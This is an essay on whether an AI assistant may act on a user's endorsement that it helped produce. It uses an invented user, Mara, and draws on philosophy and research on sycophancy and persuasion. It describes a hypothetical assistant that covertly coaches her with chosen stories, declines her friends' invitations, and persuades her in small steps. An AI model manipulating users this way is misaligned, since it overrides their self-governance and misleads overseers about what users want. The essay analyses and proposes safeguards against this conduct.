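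If the assistant would also discount this slogan and give the book about 9 hours, its verdict on the real Mara stands. If it instead wants to treat the slogan as a glimpse of her generous true self and explain her hours at the desk as a habit, it dismissed the original slogan at least partly because that slogan was about work. It should then go back to the original evidence and ask both Mara's editor and her oldest friend which facts they think it has missed, since they are likely to have opposite biases.

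The assistant should also avoid judging the two versions one after the other, because it could make its answers match without correcting the bias. A colleague could judge the second version without seeing the first. An AI system could judge it in a separate conversation, with the names and details changed.

A swap can go wrong by changing more than the moral value of the desires. If a clinician imagines that a patient wants to train for a marathon instead of wanting to starve, she also removes the malnutrition that may be impairing the patient's thinking. She could then reasonably reach a different verdict. She has to keep the impairment in both versions or assess it separately.

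Passing the swap test shows only that the helper applied the same standard to both desires. That standard may still be wrong. A helper who always sided with spontaneous desires would pass, and so would one who always believed the most articulate part of a person.

The helper can also keep her moral views and act on them openly. If a man has thought calmly for a year about taking revenge and still endorses it, his friend may refuse to help and tell him that she thinks revenge is wrong, so that he can argue with her actual reason. She should not tell him that the real him doesn't want revenge unless she has evidence from his own attitudes, as there was for Fred, who believed that hatred never justifies killing.

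## Third check: whether the AI produced the endorsement it relies on

Suppose that in January Mara's assistant had started coaching the watcher. Every morning it sent her a true story about a disciplined novelist, and whenever she turned down an invitation it congratulated her. By June she says on several calm days that she wants all 15 hours for the book, and she can explain what she is giving up. The assistant is now about to act on an endorsement it produced, although her verdict shows few signs of a faction and the assistant has no moral view about books and friends that could have biased its reading.

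### Implanted desires

Philosophers have long discussed an extreme version of this problem. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has long thought that nothing matters more than philosophy. Beth is just as gifted, but she cares about other things too and works less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and give Beth the same values without her knowledge. When Beth next reflects on her life, she finds that she cares most about philosophy, and she wholeheartedly endorses that.

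Beth passes any test based only on how her present attitudes fit together. She wants her love of philosophy to move her, judges philosophy worth her time, and has no wish to change. Bratman's account excludes her new policies at first, because they have not yet connected one period of her life to another, but after a few years they would meet his standard too. Most readers still think that Ann governs her own life and that Beth, at least at first, does not. Since the two women's values are now alike, the difference must lie in how they acquired them. According to Mele, the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. She never had a chance to weigh the new values against the old ones.

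Derk Pereboom uses similar cases in *Living without Free Will* (2001) to argue about responsibility. Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage, and in every version of the story he endorses the desire he acts on. In the first version, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to be largely self-interested. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in the first version. He finds no relevant difference between any version and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either.

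A helper doesn't need to decide whether Plum deserves blame, but she should notice that manipulation shades gradually into upbringing. Mara's parents, who taught her that idle evenings are shameful, did something similar to what Plum's did. Even if Beth is fully responsible for what she does now, as Frankfurt thought a deliberately addicted man could be, her approval doesn't justify what the dean did to her.

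### A requirement about history

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman holds, roughly, that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her reflection on the process must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that inhibit reflection.

This seems to give the right answer about Beth, who would have been furious if she had caught the brainwashers at work. But the new Beth might be grateful to them, since they gave her what she now values most. If she weren't grateful, they could implant gratitude too. Mara might likewise learn in June about the morning stories and say she is glad somebody finally pushed her.

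Christman can reply that gratitude doesn't count if the manipulation inhibited the person's reflection. That reply works when the brainwashers have made Beth unable to question her values. But Mara can still question hers after the coaching, and she may be reflecting more than she ever did, although the watcher now does most of the reflecting. To exclude her gratitude, Christman would need an account of which influences corrupt reflection. Whether her gratitude counts would then depend mostly on that account and very little on her failure to reject the process.

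People sometimes reject in advance a change that they are later right to welcome, so the assistant shouldn't give a veto to what Mara would have said in January, even though it can't influence that view now. The veto would protect her friendships, but the same rule would also protect prejudice. A man raised to despise foreigners might refuse to share an office with one if he knew that they would become friends and that the friendship would change his mind.

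### When an action changes the standard for judging it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The usual model of an AI system that acts over time is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, so the same step may score high under her old cognitive state and low under her new one.

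In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at -100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at 100. If the designers add up the scores Bob gives at the time, converting him produces a positive total from the third exposure. If they use only the final Bob's scores, the total is positive from the first. Using only Bob's initial scores protects him if he starts out uninterested. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, under this rule the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers.

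His initial scores can also lead the system to change him. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which scores to count and find that each rule either can reward influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. If Bob were a child who disliked his first piano lesson and came to love playing, few people would object. A helper can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is coaching Mara's watcher or teaching her something.

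Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build reflective endorsement into a model of this kind. They represent a person's preferences in layers, from momentary wants up to abstract values, and treat alignment as the problem of governing how those layers change. One of their constraints is that the person's dissatisfaction with a whole course of events (τ), judged by the preferences the person has when it ends (θ_T), must stay below a set tolerance. Kanwal and Tran judge at the end because people regret some things they wanted at the time, and later affirm some things that were hard at the time.

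An AI system can satisfy this constraint by serving the person well or by changing θ_T until she is content with whatever it did. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives an AI system "carte blanche" to influence people, because it ignores what they thought before.

### Two plans for Mara

An invented example shows how much the choice of standpoint matters. Under plan A, the assistant schedules 9 hours for Mara's friends and 6 for her book. Under plan B, it schedules all 15 for the book and coaches the watcher. If it does nothing, she keeps spending 10 hours on friends and 5 on the book, and her views don't change. Each row gives the ratings, from 0 to 1, that Mara would give from one standpoint.

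| Standpoint | Plan A | Plan B | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at the start | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mara after plan A | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mara after plan B | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 |

(The coached Mara rates plan A below doing nothing because she thinks a deliberate compromise is worse than mere drift.)

If the assistant goes by her initial ratings, it chooses plan A. If it goes by how satisfied each option would leave her, it chooses plan B, which scores 0.95, compared with 0.75 for plan A and 0.5 for doing nothing. Plan B is the option she initially likes least, and it scores highest because the coaching raises her rating of it so much.

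Asking her every week and adding up the answers would only delay this result. Suppose the coaching takes 12 weeks, during which she rates plan B at 0.2, whereas she would have rated plan A at 0.7. Plan B falls behind by 6 points. After the coaching, she rates plan B at 0.95, whereas she would have rated plan A at 0.75, so plan B gains 0.2 a week. It draws level at the end of week 42 and stays ahead after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases where influence is irreversible. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the influence than she could be without it, a system that adds up her ratings over a long enough period will influence her.

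Judging the assistant only over short periods would rule out a plan that takes 12 weeks to work. But it would still allow influence that works immediately, such as clickbait, and would miss harms that take months to appear.

Carroll and colleagues propose a safer standard, which they call unambiguous desirability. A course of action meets this standard only if the person would rate the action at least as highly as inaction from every standpoint the system could bring about. Plan B fails because Mara at the start rates it 0.2 and inaction 0.5. Plan A also fails, because the coached Mara rates it 0.3 and inaction 0.4. That leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this will often happen under their standard, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

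In Mara's case, the veto on plan A is hard to defend because it comes from a version of her that will exist only if the assistant carries out plan B. For each plan, the assistant could instead consult only Mara as she is before it and as she would be after it. Plan A then passes, since she prefers it to inaction both before (0.7 against 0.5) and after (0.75 against 0.5). Plan B still fails.

This amended rule has two weaknesses. It would reject a plan that Mara opposes only because she is misinformed, although the assistant can usually prevent this by informing her before it asks. It also allows manipulation in small steps. The assistant might propose half an hour less with friends each week and spend the week making the next cut seem reasonable. She would approve of each cut before and after it, and still reach 0 and 15 by summer. The assistant needs a record of her January ratings to detect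 this. The record shouldn't bind her forever, but a large gap between it and her present view is a reason to find out what happened in between.

### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran combine final endorsement with four other constraints, which they call meta-preferences. Plan B is a useful test of each.

Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. It offers Mara little protection, because coaching that silences the friends part reduces her inner conflict. Epistemic integrity requires that the system not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences. That rules out lies, but every story the assistant sent her was true. If the assistant misled her, it did so by leaving things out.

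When the system is unsure what the person wants, empowerment requires it to protect her ability to shape her own future. This counts strongly against plan B, because she can put off a manuscript for longer than she can neglect a friendship without losing it. But Kanwal and Tran describe this constraint only in words and don't say how much weight to give a lost option.

Bounded influence is the constraint that most directly targets the loophole. It compares the person's expected preferences under a plan with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limits the distance between them. If we measure distance by adding up the changes in Mara's three ratings, plan A has a distance of 0.05. Plan B changes her rating of plan A by 0.4, of plan B by 0.75 and of doing nothing by 0.1, for a total of 1.25.

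Kanwal and Tran set one limit on the distance at any moment and another on the sum of the distances over time. The limit on the sum can forbid a small, lasting change while permitting a large, late one. If plan A raises her rating by 0.05 from the first week and the change lasts a year, its total is 52 times 0.05, or 2.6. If plan B saves all the assistant's coaching for the last week and raises her rating by 1.25 then, its total is only 1.25. A budget of 2 would therefore forbid plan A and permit plan B. A limit on the distance at any moment of, for example, 0.5 would correctly permit plan A and forbid plan B. Their formula for this limit restricts how far she moves from where she would otherwise have been, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change.

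Even a well-chosen limit treats all large changes alike. If Mara learned that her oldest friend was moving abroad, her ratings might shift by more than 0.5, but the assistant should still tell her. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. As they openly say, whoever sets the baseline and the limits must already have a view about which changes are acceptable. But in the example, the limits and the protection of options exclude plan B, which the endorsement constraint favours.

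### What conversations with AI change

An AI can produce the endorsement it relies on without its developer intending it. According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard way to train language models on human feedback resembles judging by final preferences, because people compare answers after reading them. A model can therefore get a better rating by flattering its readers or hiding something from them.

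Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In an experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic model or one adjusted not to be sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1.0 on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by about 0.5. They also trusted their model more and were more willing to use it again.

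This kind of influence strengthens whichever part of a person happens to be speaking. If Mara tends to open the app on evenings when she is cross with herself for going out, a sycophantic assistant will mostly hear from the watcher and agree with it, and could end up carrying out plan B without anyone intending it.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to check 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for harmful influence. They found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

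They also found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They detected no distorted value judgements. In the typical distorted action, a user sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, then regretted it. Some users said "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

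These remarks are the closest the study comes to second-order attitudes, since the users were disowning what had moved them. But regret reveals only influence that the person has come to reject. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, and they say their figures are probably too low. The coached Mara would not appear in the figures, because she is pleased. Most users who adopted distorted beliefs still held them, and users gave conversations of this kind a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings and regrets are therefore least informative about cases where influence has succeeded.

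Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far AI systems can persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

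The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (0.05).

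When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

| Study | Beliefs or attitudes | Choices | Second-order attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Who was in the right | Intentions only | Not measured |
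| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distorted belief | Actions that users reported | Only through regret |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with policies | Donations | Not measured |

None of this establishes whether an AI system can implant a second-order volition. Researchers could test this fairly directly. They could ask people which of two conflicting desires they would like to be moved by, randomly assign them an assistant that leans towards one or the other, and repeat the question after a month of use and again after a month without it. Until someone does this, the existing results are a reason for caution about Mara's assistant, which has months to exert influence, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' systems had about a quarter of an hour.

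### How one developer uses the test

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and can sensibly leave it to Claude. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is bad for her.

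This is a sensible use of the test, and better than counting how often people return. But "would endorse" doesn't specify when the person endorses. After a year of letting an AI system write his messages to his wife, a man may endorse the arrangement because he no longer trusts himself to write them. If he had considered it beforehand, he might have been appalled. When people rely on AI for code, their answers before and after will usually be the same. The answers are most likely to differ where reliance changes what a person cares about or thinks she can do.

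The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, it should treat that as a warning sign. This check would catch some of the cases that final endorsement misses, since Mara would almost certainly ask the assistant to stop if it explained the morning stories to her in January. It would be less useful in June, when the assistant could comfortably disclose everything because she would thank it.

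### Guiding someone out of a conflict

So far the assistant has had to choose between Mara's parts or find a compromise, but it might instead try to end the conflict. A 2021 proposal describes a very capable AI that would identify the beliefs and parts a person would be better off without, and gently guide her towards the kind of realisation that makes them fade. It would do this only if, knowing what the AI knew, she would approve of the change both before and after it. It would not simply tell her what it knew.

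The proposal has attractions. People sometimes examine a belief they have lived by for years, find that they no longer hold it, and feel relieved. Requiring approval both before and after would exclude plan B. The proposal also doesn't allow the AI to remove every attitude that true information would destroy, since someone might lose her sense that life has meaning and be much worse off.

Both approvals are hypothetical. The AI predicts them and then acts on its own predictions. Suppose the assistant believes that Mara's scolding rests on the false idea that the humiliating review exposed her as lazy. It might arrange for her to come across her old university messages, in which she was already calling herself lazy, and wait for her to draw the conclusion. If the assistant is wrong about the scolding, she can't correct it, because she doesn't know it has a theory about her.

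An insight may work better when a person reaches it herself, but the assistant can respect that without keeping the project secret. It could tell her that it has an idea about where the scolding comes from, and ask whether she would like to look through her old messages with that question in mind. Similarly, therapists commonly agree with a client on what to work on without stating every conclusion in advance.

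### Safeguards, and the reply that all reflection is influenced

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but its value depends on what the helper discloses. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Mara already knows that her assistant is an AI system, so a label would add nothing. It would be more useful to show her the ratings she gave in January, the invitations the assistant has declined since, and the stories it chose to send. She could then ask for the stories it left out.

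The evidence for delay is better, since most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation wears off. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately afterwards and many months later, so we can't tell whether a week would be enough. Waiting also helps only if the influence stops in the meantime. An assistant that asked Mara to wait overnight before deciding, then sent her another story in the morning, would renew the effect.

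Outside advisers can notice changes that the person has stopped noticing. Mara's editor and her oldest friend are biased in opposite directions, but the assistant did not create either bias. She should choose her advisers before the assistant starts work, because under plan B the people most likely to object would be the ones whose invitations it had declined.

The most thorough safeguard is to separate whoever shapes a person's reflection from whoever acts on the result. Courts look more closely at a will when the person who drafted it stands to inherit, even if the signature is genuine. For the same reason, the system that talks to Mara about how she wants to live should not also run her calendar, and nobody should reward it for persuading her of a particular answer. Using a second AI system does not guarantee independence. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from several companies,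 so two assistants might both agree with whatever she said first. A more ambitious scheme would have people deliberate for thousands of years before an AI acts. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar object that an AI able to run this process reliably would already have to be well aligned.

Someone might object that these precautions protect something that doesn't exist, namely reflection free of outside influence. Mara's parents, writers' group and friends have all shaped what she thinks on reflection, without asking her permission. Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and find it implausible that we could prevent AI systems from having any. Pereboom's sequence of cases suggests that we won't find a sharp line between Plum's programmers and his parents.

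Some influences make Mara's endorsement weaker evidence than others do, even though the reply is right that there is no uninfluenced Mara for the assistant to consult. Her parents, her group and her friends pull her in different directions, and she can compare them, argue with them and avoid them. But the assistant talks to her every day, decides which friends she sees and can learn which messages work on her. If it then cites her approval as its reason for acting, her approval mostly reflects the assistant's influence.

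Consent can also change the assessment. In January, Mara might ask the assistant to help her want the book more, as people ask a trainer to make them want to run. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such a wish, because its reward functions can't explicitly score a change from one reward function to another. The assistant could agree to coach her, provided she first decided how long the coaching would last, which friendships it must not affect, and who would check on her at the end.

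If the assistant finds in June that it has been coaching Mara without being asked, it can't return her to how she was in January. It should tell her what it did, stop sending the stories, let the invitations through again and leave her alone for some weeks before repeating the question. She may still choose 0 and 15. That choice would be much better evidence of what she wants, though some of the friends she would need for a different choice may have stopped calling by then.
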